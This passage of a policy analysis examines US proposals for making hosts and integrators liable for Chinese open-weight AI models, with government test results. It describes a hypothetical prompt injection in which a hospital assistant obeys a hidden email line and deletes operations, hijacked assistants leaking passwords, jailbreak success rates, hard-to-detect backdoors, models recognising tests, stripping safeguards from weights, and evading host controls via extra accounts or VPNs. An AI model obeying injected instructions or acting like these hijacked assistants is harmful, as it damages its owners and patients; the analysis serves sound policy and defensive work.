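| Proposal | Who would owe what | To whom | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft executive order (2025) | Hosts of Chinese models: a guarantee of security, and liability for a breach | Never made public | Dropped |
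| AI LEAD Act | Firms using or running AI: damages in place of a developer beyond reach. Foreign developers: an agent to accept court papers | Injured people; the Attorney General | In a Senate committee |
| Model state bill | Developers, hosts and integrators: damages | Injured people | A template |
| Supply-chain rules | American firms: whatever a future rule on AI models forbids | Commerce Department | Power in force, no rule on AI models |
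| Entity List | Exporters: a licence before supplying a listed developer | Commerce Department | Zhipu listed, DeepSeek held back |
| Testing framework (August 2026) | Developers of closed models: access for tests, if they agree | Federal government | In place, text unpublished |
| Federal purchasing bans | Government suppliers: products free of Chinese models | Federal agencies | Bills pending |
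| Disclosure | American users of Chinese models: a notice on their websites | The public | Under discussion |

### A guarantee from the host

In 2025 the White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported this in July 2026, citing a source close to the administration. Of the American ideas, this one would have put a host closest to the position of the Rotterdam wholesaler, because the host would have owed both the guarantee and any damages, whatever Moonshot did.

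The order's text never became public, and its scope would have depended on the wording. If "host" meant only a firm that sells access, the order would have covered Fireworks but not an insurer running K3 for its own staff. "Breach" probably meant a leak or break-in that the model made possible, for example through a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave). The order probably would not have covered a customer who used a hosted model to attack somebody else.

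A guarantee is also a lot to ask of a host. A laboratory can tell an importer roughly whether a folding chair is safe, but no known test can show that a model with 2.8 trillion parameters has no backdoor. The guarantee would therefore have worked like an insurance policy, with the host as insurer. A cloud company might have raised its prices to cover the cost, or it might equally have dropped Chinese models, which is presumably what some of the order's supporters wanted.

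Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation killed the draft, along with several other plans against Chinese models. Axios names Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who has since left, as a key voice. David Sacks, an outside adviser on AI, was still attacking such restrictions in July 2026, when he wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". He has a point about their motives, since Axios' source said those labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for a ban every three to five months. But the labs' self-interest does not settle whether a host should be liable for what it sells.

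In August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* still listed the order among the government's options. No new draft has surfaced.

### Standing in for the developer

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a milder version of the idea, the *AI LEAD Act*, on 29 September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise about the product, or a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse. It would be liable for such a defect even if it had taken every care. The bill counts financial loss and damage to reputation as harm, which the EU directive does not.

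The bill defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, for themselves or for others, which includes hosts, integrators and self-hosting companies. A firm can be a deployer without holding title to the system or selling it, so the definition avoids the problem that defeated the McMillan family's claim against Amazon.

A deployer would normally owe damages only if it had substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Section 302 would make an exception when a claimant cannot bring the developer into the case because the court has no jurisdiction over it, it has run out of money, or some other obstacle keeps it from answering for the harm. The court could then make the deployer pay whatever the developer would have owed. State innocent-seller laws often make this exception for sellers, and section 302 would extend it to firms that only run the product.

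The deployer would take on only the developer's liability, so the claimant would still have to prove a case against the absent developer. For a claim about careless design, the claimant usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which is hard without the developer's records. The court may infer a defect if the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. The new EU directive is more favorable to claimants in technically complex cases.

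The bill would require the court to dismiss a deployer from the case, on request, if the deployer did not modify or misuse the system and the developer is a party within the court's jurisdiction and can pay any likely judgment. A deployer that pays in the developer's place could recover the money and its legal costs from the developer. The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. A court might apply that to the disclaimer in an open-source licence if it treats the licence as a contract with the deployer.

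The bill's definition of "substantial modification" fits open-weight models poorly. It covers only changes that the developer neither authorised nor could reasonably have anticipated, and an open licence authorises almost any change. A firm that heavily retrained a model could therefore argue that its changes were not a substantial modification.

### A hospital's cancelled operations

Suppose a hospital in Cleveland buys a scheduling assistant from a Denver company, which built it on Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and runs the model on rented servers. The company has no contract with Moonshot and has never paid it. This arrangement is realistic, since Airbnb and DoorDash both told congressional investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

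In a hypothetical case, a hospital receives an email with a hidden line telling any AI that reads it to clear the calendar. Its AI assistant obeys and deletes a week of operations. The hospital cancels 60 operations and loses $900,000. One patient, whose surgery is nine days late, suffers permanent nerve damage, and a jury would value the claim at $500,000. This kind of attack is called prompt injection, and Just Security reports that US government testers found Chinese models unusually susceptible to it.

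The patient sues the Denver company. Under the bill, anyone who designs or codes an AI system is a developer, so the company is the assistant's developer. An assistant that asked staff before deleting anything would have prevented the harm. If the jury accepts this, the company owes $500,000 for its own defective product, and section 302 is irrelevant.

The company could reply that the fault was in Moonshot's model and that, having used the model as Moonshot intended, it was only a deployer. If the court agreed, section 302 would apply. Because the harm came from a downloaded copy, an American court might well lack jurisdiction over Moonshot, in which case the company would owe the $500,000 in Moonshot's place. It could claim the money back from Moonshot, but would probably have to collect in China. A large host with a revenue-sharing agreement would be better placed, since it could try to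 withhold payments it owed Moonshot.

The hospital could also be liable, because using the assistant makes it a deployer. Its best defense is to persuade the court that the product is the assistant as a whole. The Denver company would then be a developer within the court's jurisdiction, and if it can pay, the court must dismiss the hospital from the case. If the company is bankrupt, the hospital could have to compensate its own patient for defects in software it bought in good faith.

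The bill lets the Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals sue. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that "individual" in another statute meant only a human being. Companies therefore seem to have no claim under the bill, although its findings mention harm to businesses. To recover its own $900,000, the hospital would have to rely on its contract or on state law, which the bill mostly leaves in place.

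A foreign developer that can be sued but will not pay would create a worse problem. Suppose the patient had sued a pure host, and the court found that it had jurisdiction over Moonshot. This is more likely with a federal claim than it was for Robert Nicastro, because federal courts can sometimes count a foreign company's dealings with the whole country instead of with one state. Read literally, the AI LEAD Act would then require the court to dismiss the host, because Moonshot has enough money to pay, and the patient would have to enforce the judgment in Beijing. A court might instead decide that a developer with no American assets is "unable to satisfy" a judgment. New Jersey's innocent-seller law avoids this uncertainty because its test is whether the maker has assets that a court could seize. Adding a similar test to the AI LEAD Act would probably fix the problem.

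### An agent for court papers

Title IV of the AI LEAD Act would require a foreign developer to name an agent for service of process, who accepts court papers on its behalf, before making its system available in the United States. The agent would have to be a permanent resident of the United States and agree in writing. The Attorney General would publish a register of agents and could ask a court to stop a developer without one from deploying its systems in the country.

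This would save claimants the long wait for official channels to deliver papers in China, but it would do little else. The agent need not check the product, keep documents or have any money, so it would do much less than an authorised representative in the EU. The bill also has no clause treating the appointment of an agent as consent to be sued. An injunction would bind Moonshot, but nothing in Title IV would forbid an American host from serving an unregistered developer's model. The bill has no exemption for small or free software either, so a student in Lisbon who publishes a modest model would also have to find an American agent.

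The Act would apply to every lawsuit begun after its enactment, even if the harm occurred earlier. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and there has been no sign of progress since.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, has written a template bill for state legislatures called the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. It would make every frontier model a product and its developer the manufacturer. A model counts as frontier if it can work across at least two areas of human thinking and could, without meaningful human control, cause death, serious injury or major disruption of critical infrastructure.

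The bill defines "distributor" to include a firm that makes a model available by hosting it, reselling it or providing access through an API, and "deployer" to include a firm that integrates it. Everyone in this chain whose conduct was a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of the harm would be jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the full amount from any of them.

In the Cleveland case, the patient could claim $500,000 from the Denver company without first showing that Moonshot was out of reach. If the court put 70 per cent of the responsibility on Moonshot, the company could seek $350,000 from Moonshot. This is slightly worse for the company than section 302, under which a stand-in can claim back everything, but the difference would rarely matter because either sum would be hard to collect from Moonshot.

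The model bill also lacks the AI LEAD Act's dismissal for blameless deployers, who would have to rely on the proximate-cause test instead. A host could argue that it only supplied computing and that the Denver company's design caused the harm. Courts would have to decide when that argument succeeds, so a host could not know in advance whether it would work.

The template is tougher than the AI LEAD Act on developers that publish weights. A developer is normally not liable if someone else's substantial alteration caused the harm, but this defense fails if the developer should have known that the release would enable the alteration. Moonshot could hardly use the defense if a user trained away K3's refusals. Developers must also keep test records for six years, and a court may hold missing records against them. The template would void any contract that made a host or integrator indemnify the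 developer, which would limit what Moonshot could demand in its hosting agreements.

### Powers the Commerce Department already has

The department could act against foreign models without a new law. Its Information and Communications Technology and Services programme can prohibit dealings in technology linked to foreign adversaries. Just Security argues that the department could use it to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese APIs. Officials circulated draft rules of this kind in the summer of 2025, but they were dropped along with the executive order.

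In June 2024 the department used the programme against one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. It reasoned that Russian law could compel Kaspersky to help the intelligence services, and that antivirus software has privileged access to a user's computer. The decision did not depend on how well the product worked. The equivalent step now would be to name Moonshot or another developer because of its ties to the Chinese state.

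The Kaspersky ban stopped new sales that July and updates in September. Users could lawfully keep the program, but antivirus software soon loses its value without updates, so the ban gradually affected existing copies too. An open-weight model such as K3, by contrast, works as well a year after its developer has disappeared, although it will lack information about recent events.

The connected-vehicle rule of January 2025 bans certain communication and automated-driving technology in cars if companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction designed, developed or supplied it. The software restrictions begin with model year 2027. Car makers and importers of the communications hardware must file declarations that they comply and keep the evidence. A similar rule for AI would require each host to declare whose models it runs.

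But the vehicle rule exempts open-source software if its human-readable source code is fully open and nobody has modified it for proprietary use. Open weights are not human-readable, so a similar exemption might not cover them. The department would have to decide this explicitly, since the models at issue are ones that developers give away.

The Entity List instead restricts what Americans may send to a listed company. Axios reported that listing Chinese labs would effectively cut off American access to them without a licence. That claim seems too strong for models already on the internet. Zhipu, now Z.ai, has been on the list since January 2025, yet American companies, including Hugging Face, have kept using its models. Listing Moonshot would probably disrupt its dealings with large hosts more than access to its models, because the hosts' engineers might need a licence to share technical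 information with it.

An interagency panel approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). In July 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions and Entity List designations against Chinese firms that covertly copy American models on an industrial scale (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*). He was referring to distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A penalty for distillation would punish a developer for how it built its model, but it would not require anyone hosting the model to check whether it is safe.

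### Testing, and who has to pass

The administration's testing framework of August 2026 has little bearing on Chinese models. Companies may submit closed models for government review before release, on agreed security terms. The White House does not plan to publish the text, but Axios reports that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted by Axios, said that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3". An American developer of a closed model thus faces a voluntary review, while an American host of K3 faces none. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thinks this could give Chinese open models a boost.

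An opinion piece in Just Security proposes that every sufficiently capable model, American or Chinese, should pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control before entering the American market. Regulators could withdraw a model if later tests found a flaw. The piece does not settle who would run the tests, but suggests options including an industry body under government supervision, a network of vetted auditors and an international agency. It adds that China already screens models before their public release there, though mainly for political content. A Senate draft would similarly let Washington block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

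The other plan in Just Security starts with published tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. The results would inform voluntary standards, which cloud companies and federal buyers would adopt first. The evidence could then support narrow supply-chain rules on particular models, developers and uses. The plan would cost about $60 million a year. Money is not the only constraint, since officials tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release but the results then stayed inside the department for months.

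One advantage of these plans over importer duties is that a single good public test covers every host running an unmodified copy of K3. A duty on importers would make each host repeat the test or buy it from someone else. A public test can also reduce alarm. The British and American institutes, for example, found that K3's hacking ability was well below that of other frontier models.

Both plans still depend on domestic firms. If K3 failed its test, Moonshot could ignore the result, and the ban would have effect only if American hosts had to obey it. Conditional market access therefore needs something like an importer, whose main duty would be only to check an official list. The plan based on standards also needs one, and it would mainly target cloud providers and coding platforms.

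The proposals differ mainly on whether a model's nationality should count. The plan for conditional access would apply the same tests to everyone. The proposed standards would also measure "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary", and their author expects no current Chinese model to come close to passing. If so, the standards would effectively ban Chinese models for anyone who had to follow them. That may be a defensible policy, but a host could make such a model comply only by retraining it.

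### Action since October 2026

Most of the recent activity concerns what the government buys. On 1 October two members of the House introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Under the bill, the Denver company could still sell its assistant to the Cleveland hospital, but not to a federal veterans' hospital.

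The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would require the Defense Department to ban models associated with ten named developers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The ban would also cover "derivative models" made by retraining, compressing or merging those models, so renaming a model would not exempt it. By mid-October the House had passed its own version and the Senate's was out of committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

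Other bills concern liability. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley called for liability for AI agents, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). He and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, then introduced a bill to make operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). An American firm whose agent ran on a Chinese model would be liable as the operator, whether or not US courts could reach the developer.

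A week later, Representative Lori Trahan offered a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This would do little for a victim if the developer is beyond the court's reach.

The administration has tightened controls on computing power. On 15 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule on companies that avoid chip controls by renting advanced chips in third countries. The rule may slow the next Chinese model, but it places no duty on Americans who use existing Chinese models. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on models themselves have a narrower use, since developers lose control once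 they publish the weights.

Three days later, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim would be to discourage use of the models without imposing new restrictions, according to the Reuters story, which The Jerusalem Post published as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support.

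Disclosure would at least let the Cleveland hospital know what it had bought. On 20 November, two House committees proposed a more useful form of disclosure, an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models in a product and where they came from. Their 12 recommendations also include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and testing such models systematically (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

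The committees' chairmen compare Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually paid $5 billion to have carriers remove. They add that a model is harder to trace, because a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products (House Homeland Security Committee (2026)). A bill of materials would make tracing easier, as batch numbers and supplier records do for chargers. A firm like DoorDash could also use one to see how much it would have to replace. DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It could switch most of them almost immediately, but it estimated that one would take six months.

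The committees' recommendations are not binding. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not enacted by then, including the AI LEAD Act, will lapse unless a member reintroduces it.

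## What can a host or integrator check and control?

Importer duties work only if the importer can detect a danger and prevent the harm, as the Rotterdam wholesaler can. Detecting danger is harder for a host than for the wholesaler, because the available tests measure what a model can do and cannot rule out hidden behaviour. But the host can prevent harm more easily, since its customers never receive the model and every request passes through its servers.

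### How governments measured K3's hacking ability

CAISI, the testing body in the US Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) have published the most thorough tests of Chinese open-weight models. Just Security counted five CAISI reports on such models between January 2025 and August 2026. One of them, from November 2025, evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model.

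UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. They used two tests, ExploitBench and "The Last Ones". ExploitBench contains 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a flawed version of the program and must build the most powerful attack it can, earning credit for each stage from crashing the program to running its own code on the target. In "The Last Ones", the model starts inside a simulated company network of about 20 machines and tries to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

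| Measure | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws on which the model ran its own code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two |

*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the American average on ExploitBench. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model, which scored 24 per cent and reached step 11 on average.

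K3's single complete attack shows that the model can break into a small, badly defended network by itself if somebody gives it a way in. Real networks are harder to attack, because the simulated one had no defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which stay on in the public versions, to measure those models' full ability. K3's safeguards were active but did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A host offering K3 in July therefore had a weaker hacking tool than the best American models, but one with little to prevent misuse.

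Such results go out of date quickly. In October, Moonshot AI said it had deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model matched Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks. Both statements may be true, because breaking into a network takes more than writing exploits. But a host that had relied on the July results for K3, or on Moonshot's announcement, would have underestimated K3.1 Pro. The European Commission's view that a model remains the same model after its developer trains it further makes sense for paperwork but would be a bad rule for deciding when to test again.

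### Harmful requests and hijacked assistants

The K3 assessment covered only hacking. The Ohio insurer and the Cleveland hospital have more reason to care whether an outsider can turn the assistant against its owner. CAISI calls this agent hijacking. It is also known as indirect prompt injection, the kind of attack that cleared the hospital's calendar.

In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, on 19 benchmarks. Assistants built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In the simulation, hijacked assistants sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. The same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests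 that used a common jailbreak (wording meant to get past a model's refusals), against 8 per cent for the American models. The announcement also quotes the Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates", so it was not neutral, but differences this large are hard to attribute to spin.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a test that placed hijacking attempts in the emails, calendar entries and documents of a simulated office. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When the testers used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This second result is weaker evidence because it covers only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

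GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which require the same kind of work without a stated criminal purpose. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models but fewer than the other Chinese models.

A model's country of origin is a poor substitute for testing, because two Chinese models released about a year apart behaved very differently under the same kind of attack. A model that refuses to help someone who admits criminal intent may still do the same work when the request looks like a programming exercise, so a host that tests only blunt requests could wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

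### What a passed test cannot rule out

Suppose the Frankfurt host sends a model 10,000 varied requests and gets no harmful answer. If the true rate of harmful answers is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds about 0.0003. The host can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 similar requests will produce a harmful answer. Even that rate may be too high for a large service. According to IANS, Airbnb uses a customised version of Alibaba's Qwen to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. At that volume, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean about 75 harmful summaries daily.

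The calculation works only for requests like those in the test, and a backdoor is designed to respond to different ones. If the trigger were a particular sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be about 3 × 10^23 sequences to try, which would take ten million years at a billion a second. Having the weights helps, because researchers can also examine the model's internal workings, but not enough to settle whether it has a backdoor.

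A tester can confirm a backdoor once somebody has found the trigger, but cannot confirm that a model has none. Just Security is therefore too optimistic in listing the presence of backdoors among the properties that testers can measure. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee were more cautious, concluding that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 did not include a backdoor test.

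A host that tests a model's code only on neutral prompts can miss security flaws that other prompts make more likely. Just Security reports that the security company CrowdStrike found DeepSeek-R1 up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. This need not be deliberate, since training a model to avoid some subjects could have side effects on its other work.

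A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Anzen Research, a little-known group that has published its logs, found that K3 almost always recognised when it was being evaluated. The group did not conclude that K3 was hiding bad behaviour. Still, a model's good behaviour in an obvious test is weaker evidence about ordinary use than a charger's test results, because a charger gets just as hot in a kitchen as in a laboratory.

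A host can inspect some things more easily than the weights, such as code that comes with the model. Moonshot AI's sample instructions on the K3.1 Pro download page have the user's program trust and run such code. Because it is ordinary software, an engineer can read it before running it or replace it with a trusted version.

### Who could afford to test?

The computing needed to test a model on the network attack is cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one attempt, limited to 100 million tokens, cost $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for two of Anthropic's Claude models. At Moonshot's list price for K3.1 Pro, ten full-length attempts would cost about $2,000 if nearly all the tokens were input.

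Building the tests and understanding the results are the expensive parts. ExploitBench is public, but CAISI keeps its hijacking and harmful-request tests private, and experts had to construct AISI's simulated networks. The private tests are valuable partly because developers cannot train for them. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But on an unpublished software test that CAISI built, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 per cent. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 well behind even the older Opus 4.6.

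If a competent testing programme costs $500,000 for each new model, including salaries, a host with 2,000 business customers would spend $250 per customer, while the Denver company, with perhaps 20 hospitals, would spend $25,000 per hospital. Microsoft, Amazon and Google could easily afford such a programme. A specialised host could probably afford one for its most popular models, but not for its whole catalogue. The Denver company could afford to run publicly available hijacking attacks against its own scheduling assistant, which is the test it most needs.

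A government test would spare hosts most of this expense, but each host would still need to run a short version on its own service, and repeat it after any change to the compression, instructions or filters, because results can depend on how a model is served. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers, using a compressed version because Z.ai seems to serve one. It warns that tests through a commercial service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Anzen Research found that K3's scores for misaligned behaviour and persuasion changed several-fold between two configurations, and that some of the refusal results measured the provider's filters instead of the model.

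### What hosts and integrators do now

Hosts disclose very little testing. Microsoft once said it had tested DeepSeek-R1, but it now leaves customers to evaluate the risk and safety of models it does not sell directly. According to Just Security, Amazon and Google have never publicly claimed to have tested any particular Chinese model. They may test in private, but customers cannot rely on undisclosed tests.

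Under Microsoft's terms, an insurer in Ohio that gets K3 through Microsoft's catalogue is responsible for judging the model's safety or for persuading Fireworks, which runs it, to share what it knows. An EU importer of folding chairs could not pass its duty to the buyer like this. Just Security argues that public standards would give hosts a reason to compete on assurance instead of speed. That seems right for business customers, who often have to satisfy their own auditors.

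Some integrators do more than the hosts' statements suggest. IANS reports that DoorDash's engineers downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and that the company approved the 25 families it deployed. That count includes only families that cost at least $5,000 to run, so the full number may be higher. Whatever it checks for, DoorDash already decides whether a model may be used, and a regulator could attach a duty to that decision.

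### What the documentation leaves out

An integrator that can't test much has to rely on the developer's documentation, usually a model card, which is a page published with the weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, 85 per cent stated a licence, and 75 per cent mentioned safety in some way, but only 21 per cent referred to an acceptable-use policy.

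The figure for safety overstates how much developers disclose, because the researchers counted keywords, so a card that warns that the model "may generate harmful content" counts as mentioning safety. Many cards give only such a warning, without explaining which tests the developer ran, how the model failed, or what kind of attack made it fail. They also usually don't disclose whether the developer trained the model on another model's answers, so the integrator cannot tell which model's behavior and faults it may have inherited. Popular models were no better documented than obscure ones, which suggests that customers are not demanding better cards.

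Z.ai published coding scores for GLM-5.2, a capable model, but CAISI found that the company had published none for standard tests of hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. Hosts had no official figures on these subjects until CAISI published its report three weeks after the release.

In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls, because the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A host could use such a delay to ask for the test results, and decline to offer the model if the developer didn't provide them.

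### Controls while the model is running

Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards trained into them. The House committees estimate that this takes a few thousand dollars in computing. A host's own controls therefore matter more than the developer's. AISI gives monitoring, filters and user bans as examples of measures that require control over access to the model. Moonshot loses that control when it publishes the weights, but each host has it over its own service.

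*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty measures for governing AI models in use, grouped as monitoring, verification and enforcement. For fifteen of them, the underlying technology is already in commercial use at a major provider. That does not show that any provider uses it well enough to satisfy a regulator. The ratings rest on evidence from four vendors and Ansari's own judgement, though a second person who rated seven of the measures agreed exactly on five.

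Ansari finds that these measures work only if the host cooperates and the user has low or moderate skill. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Penalties on hosts are meant to make them cooperate, which makes the first condition less of an obstacle.

The Frankfurt host could ask customers to verify their identity at sign-up, in case one wants to use K3 on its servers to break into companies. This is a small thing to ask of a business with a contract, but it is harder to apply to thousands of small accounts whose programs send requests automatically. Banks and cloud companies usually know who their large customers are, but even Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones in June 2026.

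Rate limits would slow the customer down. One attempt at AISI's simulated attack may use up to 100 million tokens, while drafting a letter about an insurance claim might take 5,000. If the host limited each new account to 5 million tokens a day, a 100-million-token attempt would take 20 days. But the customer could open 20 accounts and finish in a day, so rate limits are of little use without identity checks.

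Logs let the host notice that 20 accounts are scanning the same company's network, and give investigators records to examine after an attack. The logs also contain whatever customers typed, including patients' details if the customer is a hospital. Ansari points out that monitoring every request raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring a few large training runs, and that the law on monitoring requests is less developed than the technology.

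A filter is usually a smaller model that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. American companies already use filters, and CAISI left them on when it tested how well those companies' models resisted misuse. Filters would improve on K3's own refusals, but GLM-5.2's results show how hard filtering is. A filter that looks for malicious wording would miss an attack presented as a programming task, while one strict enough to block all exploit-writing would also block security teams, as Hugging Face found after its break-in.

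Once the host is sure enough, it can suspend the account. The customer may then move to another host or run the model without one, but will have lost time. If the identity check worked, the host will also have the customer's name.

These controls, such as a filter outside the model, also keep working after the model is retrained. Many companies retrain a model on a host's platform, which can weaken its refusals even when the training data are harmless, as Tse and colleagues note. An integrator that retrains a model should still test it again, since the developer's test results no longer describe the model it is selling.

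### Limiting what the model may do

An integrator can also limit what the model can access and do, which does not depend on spotting malicious requests. The Denver company's assistant needed to read email and propose appointments, but not to delete them unasked. If it had been unable to run programs or email addresses outside the hospital, a hijacker could not have used it to install malware or send out passwords, however badly the model behaved.

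This is also the most practical defence against a backdoor. Even if K3 contains triggers, the Denver company can make sure they do little harm. The method has limits. Customers buy assistants to save work and will tire of approving every step, and a coding tool is harder to confine than a scheduling assistant because its output is a program that may run elsewhere with full permissions.

A company that runs the model for itself has to do all of this alone. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access control, logging, monitoring and hostile testing among the jobs that local deployment shifts to the user. Large banks have staff for this work, but a small clinic probably does not.

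### Replacing the standard, the batch number and the recall

The tests by CAISI and AISI report how a model compares with others but, unlike a charger standard, set no pass mark, so a host has to decide how much hijacking is too much. Proposals to make tests a condition of sale would have to set one. They would also have to fix the method, because small differences in set-up can change the score. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report and 24 per cent in the joint assessment two weeks later. The attacks would also have to be replaced regularly, or developers would train their models to withstand the old ones.

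A model file is easier to identify than a charger. Any computer can calculate a file's hash, a short code that changes if any digit in the file changes, and a host can compare it with the hash of the file that officials tested. But compressing a model changes its hash while barely changing its behaviour, so a record of the hash alone would make a compressed copy of a known model look new. The "AI bill of materials" that the House committees want would therefore need to name both the original model and the file in use.

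A host can cut off all its own customers from a model at once and get a repaired version to them just as fast, whereas the Newark wholesaler might get back 6 per cent of the chargers in people's homes. But a sudden withdrawal can also do harm. DoorDash would need six months to replace one of its Chinese models, and a hospital whose scheduling system stopped overnight would be cancelling operations again. Unless the danger were urgent, an authority would do better to set a deadline for replacing the model and order tighter limits on it until then.

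## Which uses and harms would escape?

A host that withdraws a model cuts off only its own customers, so the value of importer duties depends on how easily users can get the model elsewhere. Some users have much stronger reasons to seek it out than others.

### Ways round a host

Self-hosting is the most complete way to escape importer liability. A company that has the weights can run them offline in a private data centre, where regulators have little chance of learning which model it uses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. The company also avoids a host's filters and identity checks, and can remove most of the developer's safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites the House committees as reporting that doing this to Zhipu's newest open-weight model cut its refusal rate from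 roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent.

The largest models need expensive hardware, so most people who want to run one privately will have to rent a server, and the cloud provider could check their identity. Ansari describes proposals to require these checks for customers who train advanced models. Extending them to customers who only run models would reach some users whom no importer serves, though the provider might not know which model a customer was running.

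Users can also buy access from Moonshot or from a host in a third country. Tom's Hardware notes that a VPN, which makes a user appear to be somewhere else, lets an individual or small company get around a national block, although limits on apps and payments still work. The Ohio insurer is unlikely to try this, because it needs a contract, an invoice and something to show its auditors.

Deleting a model's page on Hugging Face would leave copies on other sites and on file-sharing networks that have no owner to receive an order. By 2025 Hugging Face alone held more than two million public models, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, and users were increasingly publishing their own adaptations. Somebody can upload K3 under a new name that a search for the old one would miss.

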